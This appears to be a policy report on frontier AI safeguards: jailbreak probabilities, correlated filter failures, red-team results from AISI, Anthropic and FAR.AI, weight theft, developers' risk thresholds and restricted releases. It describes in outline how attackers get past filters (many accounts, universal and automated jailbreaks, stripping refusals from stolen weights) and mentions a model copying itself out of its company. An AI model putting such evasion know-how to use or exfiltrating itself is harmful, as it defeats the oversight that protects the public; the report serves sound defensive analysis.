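Banning accounts can reduce risk more than improving the filter. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of attempts and the developer closes an account after three blocked requests. An attacker with one account then has a 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%, chance of success. But an attacker who can open 34 accounts gets 102 attempts and has about a 64% chance. A Safeguards Report should therefore include the number of accounts a tester can open undetected. The number of attackers also matters. If 1,000 people each try with one account, about 30 will get an answer.

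Building a weapon usually takes more than one answer, and in that case assuming that attempts are independent overstates the filter's protection. If an attacker needed eight separate answers and had 100 independent attempts at the 99% filter, the chance of getting all eight would be about 1 in 120,000. Real attackers look for a universal jailbreak, a reusable method that gets past the safeguards on most dangerous requests in a field. Someone who finds one may get all eight answers in an afternoon. The residual risk therefore depends mainly on how hard such a method is to find, which is difficult to infer from a filter's average success rate.

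Dependence between attempts can also favour the defender, because someone who sends the same blocked request 100 times may gain almost nothing over sending it once. But skilled attackers change their approach after each failure, so testers often report how many hours of expert work it took to break a system.

### When layers fail together

Developers rarely depend on one filter. If two filters each miss 1% of harmful requests and their misses are independent, only one request in 10,000 gets past both. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for the general case. If the filters miss with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss the same request is

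p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The table below applies this formula to two filters that each stop 99%. To isolate the effect of the layers, it still treats separate attempts as independent.

| Correlation between the filters' misses | Chance that one request passes both | Chance that at least one of 100 passes both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.51% | 40% |
| 1 | 1% | 63% |

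Even a weak correlation of 0.1 between the two filters' failures makes a successful attack about ten times as likely as it would be if they failed independently. At a correlation of 0.5, the second filter is still worth having because it stops half of the requests that get past the first, but a developer who assumed independence would have expected it to stop 99%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around two small open models from 2023 and tried to elicit answers to 100 harmful requests. Without any safeguard, their main attack succeeded 74% of the time against the more weakly trained model. A separate classifier cut this to 3%, another safeguard cut it to 65%, and the other five made no measurable difference. A second kind of attack, using a thirtieth of the search effort, got past the classifier 19% of the time. A safeguard's measured strength therefore depends heavily on the attacker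 and the method of attack.

The researchers also found that the safeguards tended to fail on the same requests, but no pair of safeguards clearly overlapped more than two separate runs of the same attack on the unprotected model, which had a correlation of 0.62. Much of the overlap arose because some requests are easier to get answered, whatever safeguards are in place. The 0.62 correlation cannot be used in the formula above, because the attacker adapted the wording to each safeguard and the formula applies only when both filters receive identical requests.

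Wherever the data allowed a clear comparison, more attacks got through the combined safeguards than separate measurements of each layer had predicted. The predicted refusal rate for harmless requests was also too low, at 60% against a measured 83%. Today's large models have far better safeguards, so these percentages won't apply to them, but developers still have the same reason to test the whole system together.

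The remaining risk also depends on how the developer connects the layers. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system in which a cheap classifier checks every conversation and passes suspicious ones, about 10% of the total, to a more accurate and expensive one. The system blocks a conversation only if both classifiers flag it, so an attacker needs to evade just one of them. If each independently missed 1% of harmful conversations, the pair would miss about 2%. This arrangement saves money, but it is safe only if the cheap classifier flags nearly everything harmful. The researchers set it to do so, which was practical because its flags only send conversations to the second classifier for checking.

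### How well safeguards have held in tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tries to break AI developers' safeguards, often with the developers' cooperation. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says its testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. The answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

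The effort needed to break safeguards rose sharply for some models. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier system with a publicly known weakness. The later system took more than seven hours and required a new method, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer. This is strong evidence that safeguards can delay attackers. It is weaker evidence about actual harm, because the comparison measured whether the models complied, not whether a novice could have used the answers.

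AISI found that safeguards were much weaker outside biology, even within the same model, and that basic attacks still worked on some recent systems. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. Among models in one public competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much effort companies put into their defences, and says a more capable model can be easier to attack if the company does not also improve its monitors. These findings are a reason for caution about OpenAI's expectation that most deployments will reuse existing safeguards with little new testing.

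Anthropic's researchers have published unusually detailed results for their own classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues paid people to look for universal jailbreaks using eight target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a jailbreak as serious if it produced answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

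| Classifiers protecting the model | Attackers' queries | Serious bypasses | Bypasses per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for requests and one for answers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| One that reads requests and answers together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| A cheap one that passes suspicious conversations to a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |

Reading requests and answers together appears to halve the rate of serious bypasses, but two bypasses are very few to judge by. If the systems in the first two rows were equally strong, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in four. The time attackers needed also suggests that reading them together helps. Four bypasses of the oldest system got answers to all eight questions, and each took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one bypass of the system in the second row did so, and it took 100 hours.

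The final version adds a classifier that monitors the model's internal activity. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts to bypass the safeguards, nobody found a method that made the model answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. The system flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, compared with 0.38% for the first generation. A low false-alarm rate matters for safety as well as convenience, because a company will be reluctant to keep a filter that blocks many paying customers.

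The paper also shows how much the result depends on who is testing. No participant in the paid programme found a complete jailbreak for the system in the table's third row, but outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generated universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such automation weakens any safety case that measures security in hours of human work, because each year an attacker may be able to do more in the same number of hours.

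More recent results allow a comparison between companies. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI security, tested four leading models with attacks built from more than 60 publicly documented techniques. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), says each model faced 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as biology or hacking.

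FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Random search cost about $58 per universal jailbreak for Grok and $278 for Gemini. For the other two models, FAR.AI could only calculate that finding one would cost more than $14,200.

These results are consistent with AISI's success in breaking everything it tested, because FAR.AI used known techniques, which a well-prepared developer has already defended against, while AISI's experts could invent new ones. FAR.AI describes its standard as a minimum. Even for known techniques, the true success rate could be up to about 0.3% when 1,000 random attempts all fail. A regulator could reasonably treat a failed test as proof that safeguards are inadequate, but should not treat a pass as proof that they are sufficient.

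Differences between companies' safeguards also limit what one developer can achieve. A user whom Claude refuses can try Grok, so strong safeguards on one model reduce total risk only to the extent that that model could give dangerous help unavailable elsewhere. AISI still sees value in defending the most capable models well, because this gives governments and companies time to prepare before cheaper models with the same abilities appear.

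### If someone steals the weights

All these tests assume that attackers reach the model through the company's servers. Someone who steals the weights avoids most of the safeguards, and AISI notes that even the trained refusals can be removed with few resources.

Suppose safeguards remove 99% of a model's risk, but there is a 5% chance each year that someone steals the weights and restores the full risk. The expected risk is then about 6% of the unprotected level, six times what it would be if theft were impossible. Improving the safeguards from 99% to 99.9% would lower this total by only about 14%, while halving the chance of theft would lower it by about 42%. The calculation assumes that the thief is as dangerous as all the users the safeguards would have stopped. This may overstate the risk from an ordinary criminal, who would need a lot of computing power, and understate the risk from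 a hostile state.

In 2023 OpenAI based its security requirements on a model's risk level before mitigation, so that nobody could get around the other safeguards by stealing the model. Campos and colleagues also give protection against theft its own control indicators, which they want outsiders to audit. OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for independent security audits but describes the controls mostly as general principles, such as giving staff only the access they need. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that nobody can judge a company's security from such principles, and suggests that the company instead publish the results of attempted break-ins or name the attackers it expects to withstand.

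Safeguards that change what a model has learned are the most likely to survive theft. AISI reports early evidence that removing certain harmful material from the training data can keep a model from learning dangerous skills while preserving useful ones. It is still unclear how precisely this works in practice. If it does work, a developer could retest the model without its other safeguards and give it a lower capability level, which would also apply to a stolen copy.

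## What each risk level stops: deployment, development and access to the weights

Tests before and after safeguards matter only if the results change what a developer may do with a model. A framework can bar the developer from releasing the model, training it further, or giving staff and software ordinary access to the weights. These restrictions burden the developer to very different degrees, so it may impose them at different levels of risk.

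### OpenAI's 2023 rule

Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI could deploy a model only if its score after mitigation was Medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that score was High or lower. If a model scored High before mitigation, OpenAI therefore could not release it until safeguards lowered the score to Medium or lower. If a model scored Critical before mitigation, OpenAI had to stop developing it until safeguards lowered the score to High or lower. A score of High before mitigation also required tighter security, even if other safeguards later lowered the score. The table applies these rules to the main combinations of scores.

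| Score before mitigation | Score after mitigation | Release | Further development | Tighter security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Medium | Allowed | Allowed | Not triggered |
| High | High | Stopped | Allowed | Required |
| High | Medium | Allowed | Allowed | Required |
| Critical | Critical | Stopped | Stopped, except for safety work | Required |
| Critical | High | Stopped | Allowed | Required |
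| Critical | Medium | Allowed | Allowed | Required |

Each of these rules applied even if a model was only forecast to reach the relevant risk level, and the safeguards had to be ready by the time it did. For a model at Critical risk before mitigation, OpenAI also wanted dependable evidence that it would not start a Critical-risk task unless someone explicitly told it to.

Under the rule, OpenAI could release a model that scored High or Critical before mitigation if safeguards brought its score down to Medium or below. People often misread this as a ban on releasing any model that scores High before mitigation. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, incorrectly reported that OpenAI would not release a model that scored High or Critical before mitigation, or Medium or above afterwards.

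Under the misreading, no safeguard could make such a model fit for release, so a developer would have little commercial reason to build one. A law based on the misreading would have banned ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, both of which OpenAI treated as High for biology in 2025. OpenAI had replaced the 2023 rule by then, but only in April of that year. In February, its update for the AI summit in Paris still described both limits as current (OpenAI, 2025).

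In 2023, OpenAI defined deployment as releasing a technology for external impact, and development as work that enhances the technology. A company that uses a finished model to write its own software is arguably doing neither. So even if a model still scored High after mitigation, OpenAI could have used it internally without breaking either limit, although the security rule might have confined it to restricted environments.

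### Two scenarios from the framework

OpenAI illustrated the rule with two invented cases. In one, a monthly report raises a newly trained model's pre-mitigation score for persuasion to High, meaning it could influence people about as well as someone able to change opinion across a country. The chair of the Safety Advisory Group accepts the evidence. OpenAI must then not release the model until its post-mitigation score is Medium or lower, and must protect the weights from whoever is most likely to want this ability, probably foreign disinformation groups.

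Staff then consult other teams and propose safeguards. The advisory group agrees to the plan, the company's leaders approve it and the board does not overrule them. Testers keep scoring the model with and without safeguards. Without them it stays at High, and with them it falls to Medium. The lower score has to hold for the rest of development, and an outside auditor has to confirm it, if OpenAI can find a qualified one. OpenAI then releases a model that still scores High before mitigation. (The same model would not trigger a hold today, because OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025.)

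In the other case, a better prompting technique leads staff to forecast Critical cyberattack risk within six months, and they ask for an urgent review. The advisory group and the chief executive accept the forecast, and OpenAI stops training the model until safeguards can keep its score after mitigation at High or lower. OpenAI also has to secure the weights against every new kind of attacker that a Critical model would attract.

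OpenAI's chief executive approves a plan, the board does not overturn it, and staff test the model every month with and without safeguards. OpenAI can resume the training that will take the model to Critical once the tests support a score of High after mitigation and an auditor, if one is available, has confirmed that score. It still cannot release the model, because release requires a score of Medium.

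In the cyber case, the tests take place before the model reaches Critical, so all the evidence that the safeguards work comes from a weaker model. OpenAI does not discuss this problem. A sandbox that contains the current version may not contain the next one, especially if the model gets better at breaking into computers. A developer would do better to resume training in short stages and retest the safeguards after each one than to finish the run after a single successful test.

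### The 2025 rule

OpenAI's 2025 framework has no post-mitigation score. It requires adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys a model with High capability, and suitable security while OpenAI develops one. A model with Critical capability also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before formally classifying it.

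The requirements at High differ between hazards. For biology, OpenAI requires protection against misuse before it offers the model to outsiders. For cyberattacks, it also requires protection against a misaligned model before large-scale use inside the company, which partly closes the gap in the 2023 rule. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* finds that the new framework addresses misalignment during internal deployment much better than the old one did, but considers the proposed safeguards inadequate. For self-improvement, the only safeguard listed at High is security. OpenAI treats that level mainly as a deadline for preparation, because a Critical model will require large investments in safety and security that take a long time to make.

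If a model reaches Critical for any of the three hazards, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. No such standard existed in 2025, so the company first had to write one and then meet it. This condition is weaker than it appears, because a company can finish writing a standard without showing that anything works, and may write it while a particular model is waiting. A regulator could make the rule firmer by requiring the developer to publish the standard before any model comes close to the Critical level.

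OpenAI expected to update its framework before any of its models reached Critical. But according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was still rewriting it on 18 August 2026, when Astra might already have reached that level. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and, in the same post, judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. A Critical rating, like a High one, can therefore delay a release without preventing it.

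Read literally, the 2025 halt covers safety work too, since it lacks the exception that OpenAI made in 2023. Halting that work would be self-defeating if the model needed more alignment training to meet the new standard. In practice, OpenAI made the exception anyway. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that, while much of the work on Astra was on hold, the company prioritized moving safety and alignment work to its more secure systems.

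OpenAI has since added an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use, as described in its *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, sets out separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. The company's legal companion document is narrower. It covers externally deployed models, and applies to internal ones only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

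### How six developers' rules compare

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version of the company's policy, keeps a structure close to OpenAI's 2023 rule. Meta rates a model as Moderate or lower, High, or Critical before mitigation, and releases a High or Critical model only if safeguards reduce the risk to Moderate. Google uses Critical Capability Levels for severe harm and Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but less than severe. The table compares these policies with the halt rules that Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published in 2025.

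| Developer | What triggers the hold | What stops | Does internal use count? | What ends the hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | High or Critical capability | Deployment at High; further development at Critical | Yes at Critical, and for large-scale use at High for cyberattack | At High, safeguards that sufficiently minimise severe risk; at Critical, a specified standard and safeguards that meet it |
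| Google, 2026 | A Critical or Tracked Capability Level | External deployment; also further development if security is inadequate | High-risk internal use counts for AI research and misalignment, but not for misuse | Acceptable remaining risk and adequate security |
| Meta, version 2 | High or Critical risk before mitigation | Deployment at High; deployment and development at Critical | Yes, as Meta lists internal use among its types of deployment | Safeguards that reduce the risk to Moderate or lower |
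| Microsoft, 2025 | A risk that the company cannot sufficiently mitigate | Development and deployment | The pause covers development but does not name internal use | Better mitigation that meets the risk |
| Amazon, 2025 | A critical capability that existing safeguards cannot adequately control | Deployment | The halt rule names only deployment | Additional safeguards |
| xAI, 2025 | A result outside a set limit, such as answering at least 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries | Deployment | The limits are for deployment | A result within the limit |

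Microsoft's promise to pause covers the most activities, but outsiders can't easily check whether its trigger has been met. The pause begins only after the company concludes that its safeguards have failed, whereas a capability threshold can trigger a pause while engineers are still building safeguards. xAI's limit is much easier to check, but a very capable model can pass by refusing to answer the test questions.

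Google separates release from development more sharply than OpenAI does. If a model reaches a dangerous level for biology or hacking, Google can keep training it without safeguards on its use, provided the weights are secure enough. Google considers background checks and access limits sufficient protection against misuse by its own staff. For AI research and misalignment, it also requires safeguards before high-risk internal use, because a model could cause these harms without an outside user.

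Google can also lift a hold for reasons unrelated to how well its safeguards work. It can count a release as low risk if other public models have similar abilities and few protections, and it can accept weaker security if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. Both may be reasonable for a particular model, but a regulator cannot assume that a model has become harder to misuse because Google has lifted a hold on it.

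Meta can class a model as Critical, and so stop developing it, if the model introduces new catastrophic risks whose likelihood or severity the company cannot adequately estimate or limit. The condition for resuming development is less clear. Meta's summary table requires catastrophic risks to be "within acceptable levels", while the accompanying text requires safeguards that bring the risk down to Moderate or lower, so a company under pressure could choose the table's looser wording.

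Before testing a new model on a small percentage of users, Meta also does a preliminary assessment if the model is likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than those it has tested this way before. It adds safeguards if the risk has risen materially. Without this assessment, a test on 1% of a very large user base could expose millions of people to a model that nobody had assessed.

### Access to the weights

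Security restrictions usually take effect first, and they limit the company's own staff as well as outsiders. In 2023 OpenAI said that if a model scored High before mitigation, it might restrict access to a short list of named people, require strict approval for each new request, and run the model only in environments where technical controls could limit what it did.

Google recommends a security level for each dangerous capability, on a scale it adapted from RAND, a research institute. For biology, hacking and manipulation it recommends level 2+, which is meant to withstand insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. For a model that has substantially accelerated AI development it recommends level 3, which may include controls that prevent any one person from accessing the weights alone. For a model that could replace any of Google's teams working on AI capabilities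 at about the same cost, it recommends level 4, which may involve isolating the weights further and strengthening the data centres.

Google weighs these levels against the harm they could do to innovation. It accepts that states might want to steal a model that is good at hacking, but expects automated defences and other adaptation to limit the damage, and concludes that stronger security is probably not worth the harm to innovation. In biology, it argues that the people the model would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it. That argument is incomplete, because someone more skilled could steal the weights and publish them, and novices could then use the model without breaking into anything.

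Strict security can also stop development without a separate rule. Meta says some Critical models would need such tight limits on access to the weights that active development could not continue, because it requires a larger team. However, Meta promises to protect the weights of a Critical model only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". It attaches no such qualification to High models, which are less dangerous.

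### Choosing the threshold

A developer that sets its thresholds low will hold back some harmless models, and one that sets them high may release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let H be the harm from a catastrophe, and p the chance that releasing the model as it stands would lead to one. Suppose a hold of t months allows the developer to build safeguards that remove a share s of this risk, and that each month of delay costs society B in lost benefits. Holding the model back is worthwhile if

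s × p × H > t × B,

or equivalently if

p > tB / (sH).

The threshold should be the capability level at which p reaches this value. For example, suppose a catastrophe would do $200 billion of damage, safeguards would remove 90% of the risk, and a two-month hold would cost $500 million per month. The hold is then worthwhile if p is above about 0.6%. If the model would also help defenders prevent $2 billion of cyber damage each month, the break-even p rises to about 2.8%. But if the developer has prepared most of the safeguards in advance and needs a hold of only two weeks, it falls to about 0.7%. Preparing safeguards early therefore makes a low threshold much cheaper.

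Nobody can estimate p this precisely, and a sum of money is a poor measure of deaths. The calculation also leaves out who is harmed: the company loses sales during a hold, but people outside it would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe. If the company considers only its own losses, it will set the threshold higher than society should want. Regulators therefore have good reason to examine the thresholds as well as whether companies obey them.

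### What a hold costs

Delay has drawbacks, though few companies have quantified them. OpenAI said in August 2026 that securing its research systems had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models used to produce their output. The monitoring continues to use computing power after the hold ends. OpenAI also warned customers that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks unrelated to security.

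The clearest example of a lost benefit is in computer security, because the same ability serves attackers and defenders. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that by November 2026, OpenAI's researchers and a model built for security work had found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity. The model also helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Under a complete ban on using the model, defenders would have had to find these flaws some other way.

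The same figures show why an unrestricted release would be dangerous, since attackers would want those 588 exploits for unknown flaws. Mozilla had only begun to release its fixes when the results appeared. If attackers and defenders get a model on the same day, attackers can use a flaw at once, while defenders have to write a fix, test it and persuade people to install it.

How much defenders lose from a hold depends mostly on what attackers already have. A delay of a few weeks changes little for either side if no other model has similar abilities, but if attackers can already use a comparable model while defenders wait, the hold may make things worse. OpenAI has tried to reduce this loss by giving its most capable cyber models to vetted defenders first.

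### High thresholds or early ones

High thresholds keep a company's attention on the most serious dangers, which is the reason OpenAI gives for its high bar for severe harm. OpenAI also said in April 2025 that its most advanced models could not yet cause severe harm in areas such as biology or hacking, even without safeguards. A lower threshold would have delayed those models for little benefit. If many holds end without revealing any real danger, staff may also begin to treat them as a formality.

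Waiting can also lead to better safeguards, because engineers know more about a danger once they have a model that poses it. Google says it cannot always anticipate which protections future models will need, so it may choose them when a model reaches the relevant level. It also says that strong security at one company achieves little if competitors do not match it. This is true when many companies' models share an ability, but less so when only one model has it, because a thief could not get the ability elsewhere.

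Critics of OpenAI's first framework wanted lower thresholds. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thezvi welcomed the policy but thought that the Critical thresholds and the High threshold for autonomy were too high, and warned that "all could be lost" if OpenAI got them wrong. The 2023 definition of Critical for autonomy supports this criticism, because a model could meet it by being able to copy itself out of the company under the security then in place. If a halt had begun only when testers confirmed this ability, OpenAI would already have been unable to be sure of containing the model. OpenAI's use of forecasts reduced this problem only if the forecasts were accurate.

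Capabilities can also arrive faster than a company expects. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High for biology three months after saying that its models could not yet cause severe harm in that field. Three months may be enough to improve a filter, but it is very little time to rebuild the security of a large computing system, so a threshold meant to start that work has to be reached well before models become dangerous.

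The breach of Hugging Face is more direct evidence, because it happened before OpenAI's strictest development rules applied to any of its models. It shows that a company needs strong isolation and monitoring during development well before a model can cause the catastrophes for which OpenAI designed the Critical level. The breach was far smaller than those catastrophes, so it does not show that the level was wrong for them.

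A developer can get much of the benefit of early thresholds without stopping all work early. Isolating and protecting the weights takes a long time to set up and affects users little, so it should begin at a low threshold. Safeguards against public misuse can wait until release is near, provided there is time to test them. Halting training is the most disruptive measure and makes sense at a higher threshold, but it should take effect while the developer can still contain the model. That threshold therefore has to depend on the strength of the company's security as well as the model's capabilities.

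## Restricting users and uses instead of withholding the model

A developer can often offer a model to fewer people or for fewer tasks instead of releasing it fully or withholding it completely. OpenAI recognised in 2023 that giving a model only to trusted parties can lower its risk level after mitigation, because that level depends on the deployment as well as the model. In February 2025, OpenAI listed such limits among its containment measures.

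In June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5, the public version, has safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Claude Mythos 5, for selected defenders, doesn't have the hacking safeguards. Anthropic also planned a version for biologists without the biology safeguards but with the hacking ones. All three have the same capability before mitigation, but a criminal would get different help from each, so each needs its own assessment of the remaining risk.

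A rough calculation shows how much the number of users matters. Suppose one user in 10,000 would try to use a model for a serious attack. A public release to a million people would reach 100 attackers, and safeguards that stopped 99 of them would leave one. Releasing the model without safeguards to 10,000 unvetted people would also reach one attacker on average, so the two releases would be about equally risky. Vetting that kept out 90% of attackers would make the restricted release ten times safer, but expanding it to 100,000 people would cancel that advantage. In practice, restricted release probably compares less favourably than this, because attackers have more reason than most people to seek out a model without safeguards and can do more with it if they get access.

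### What developers can restrict, and how the limits fail

Developers vet users by checking who they are, what work they do and how well they protect their accounts. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), individuals who want fewer safeguards for security work show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. Those that want to simulate attacks must also confirm that they run background checks, use company-controlled devices and limit outgoing network connections. OpenAI requires individuals to protect their accounts with a physical security key.

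An approved user might resell access, a criminal might steal an account, or an employee of an honest company might act dishonestly. OpenAI bans resale. Anthropic requires approved organisations to replace their API keys, the codes that let software use the model, at least every seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working. Neither measure stops an approved user from secretly passing on the model's answers. Anthropic also accepts an organisation's own statement that it has the required security controls, so the vetting depends partly on the applicant's honesty.

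A developer can also ban certain tasks for all users. Anthropic forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system until it stops working, in every tier of its programme. Filters can enforce such bans by checking each request, but they often cannot determine the user's intent. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to attack its own systems, may ask for the same exploit as a thief. OpenAI lets approved users test only systems that they own or have permission to test, but a model usually cannot verify ownership or permission from a conversation. A filter strict enough to stop the thief will also block the tester unless the developer knows who is asking, so task bans work better alongside vetting.

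A developer can limit a model's tools and autonomy by setting up its software so that the model cannot browse the web, run programs or work on long tasks without supervision. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), several experts warned that skilled programmers could easily get around such limits or that the limits might drive development underground. A user could get around them, for example, by copying the model's commands into a program that runs them automatically.

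A stricter option is to give customers the model's finished work but no direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a product in which Mythos scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer cannot ask Mythos to write an exploit, and a person has to approve each fix. The list could still help an attacker, so the developer needs to make sure customers scan only their own code.

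Rate limits, which the company's servers enforce automatically, cap how many requests a user can make in a given period. They can slow attacks that need a lot of computation. They fail if an attacker can open many accounts, and they offer little protection if a single answer is enough, since one working exploit may compromise thousands of computers. A tight limit may even hurt defenders more than attackers, because someone securing a large program has to find nearly all of its serious flaws, while an attacker may need only one.

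Another option is to build a narrower model. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic kept cybersecurity tasks out of the training of Claude Opus 5. This limit does not depend on checking users and could survive theft of the weights. But hacking draws on general skills. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes the hacking ability of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to its strong coding and reasoning. Leaving out cybersecurity tasks may therefore remove only part of the ability. Anthropic still gave Opus 5 a filter that passes risky security requests to an older model.

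Staged expansion applies any of these limits at first and relaxes them as evidence accumulates. The developer decides when to move to the next stage, ideally using results from the last one. Experts surveyed by Uuk and colleagues thought this was a good way to find problems early, but noted that some risks appear only at large scale and that criminals can wait for the full release. A first stage without incidents among 50 careful companies is therefore weak evidence about what would happen with 50 million users.

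### What experts thought of these measures in 2024

Uuk and colleagues surveyed experts on the effectiveness of 27 measures against the risks of large general-purpose models. They invited 303 specialists and received 76 complete responses (25%). The respondents worked on AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that each measure would reduce four kinds of harm, including disruption of critical sectors and discrimination. They could also mark a measure as not yet feasible, and each chose the ten measures they thought would work best together.

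Staged deployment, identity checks and bans on high-stakes uses were not among the researchers' eight priority measures. More than half the experts agreed with each priority measure for every kind of harm, and more than 40% chose it as one of their ten. Agreement ranged across the harms from 51% to 84% for filtering requests and answers, and from 62% to 87% for outside audits before release.

Identity checks did worst of the three measures, scoring relatively low both on their own and in combinations. Nine percent of experts called them infeasible, the highest share for any measure. Bans on high-stakes uses drew mixed ratings but ranked higher when experts chose combinations, perhaps because a ban is more useful if the developer knows who its users are. At least 91% of experts considered each measure in the survey feasible, including staged deployment.

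Vetting may still help against hacking, even though identity checks received low ratings. The researchers favoured measures that helped with all four kinds of harm, and identity checks do little about bias in a model that honest people use. In their comments, several experts said that identity checks could work better against concrete dangers such as biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure, especially when the attacker is unsophisticated. They expected states and other advanced attackers to get around the checks.

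The experts in the survey gave identity checks low ratings even though Uuk and colleagues had told them to assume that the law required each measure, developers carried it out well and a competent regulator oversaw it. In an earlier pilot, 15 people rated 37 measures, and restrictions on users with a history of misuse were among the five lowest-rated. One participant objected that it was "too easy to open new accounts".

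The survey measured opinion, and its sample was small. Only 7.9% of respondents worked in industry, compared with 17.2% of those invited, so it may have missed people who knew how such checks work in practice. It also took place before developers had tried vetting users of models that could find and exploit serious flaws without human help. The 2026 programmes provide more direct evidence, although most of it comes from the companies that run them.

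### Claude Mythos and the public version that followed

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. The model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had developed many working exploits without human guidance. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic judged that it first needed better safeguards to detect and block the model's most dangerous answers, which it planned to try on a less risky model.

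Anthropic offered the model through a programme called Project Glasswing instead of withholding it completely. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Partners could use the model to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, and to run penetration tests. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

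By June, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The figure shows that defenders used the access productively, but many of the flaws may have remained unfixed. Anthropic said the bottleneck had become checking, reporting and fixing them.

Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It chose organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked, and for most of them it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports, citing the Financial Times, that NATO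 and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had also received access.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the public release came less than three months after the restricted one. On 2 June, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. On 9 June, it launched Fable 5 and called the model's safeguards "robust enough for a general release". Anthropic explained that it had been improving them for months, but its public judgment changed within a week.

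Fable 5's filters screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competing one. When a filter flags a request, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it and Anthropic tells the user. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The filters are deliberately broad and initially sent most biology and chemistry questions to Opus, so the public release gave many biologists little of the new model's ability in their own field.

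The test results were good but did not prove the filters secure. Participants in a paid programme spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none. An outside partner sent Fable 5 single requests for help with cyberattacks, some using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test. Anthropic said that it probably could not prevent every jailbreak, and that it aimed to make jailbreaks slow and costly enough for it to catch attackers before they could use them widely. To help with this, it began keeping data from Fable and Mythos, including business customers' data, for 30 days.

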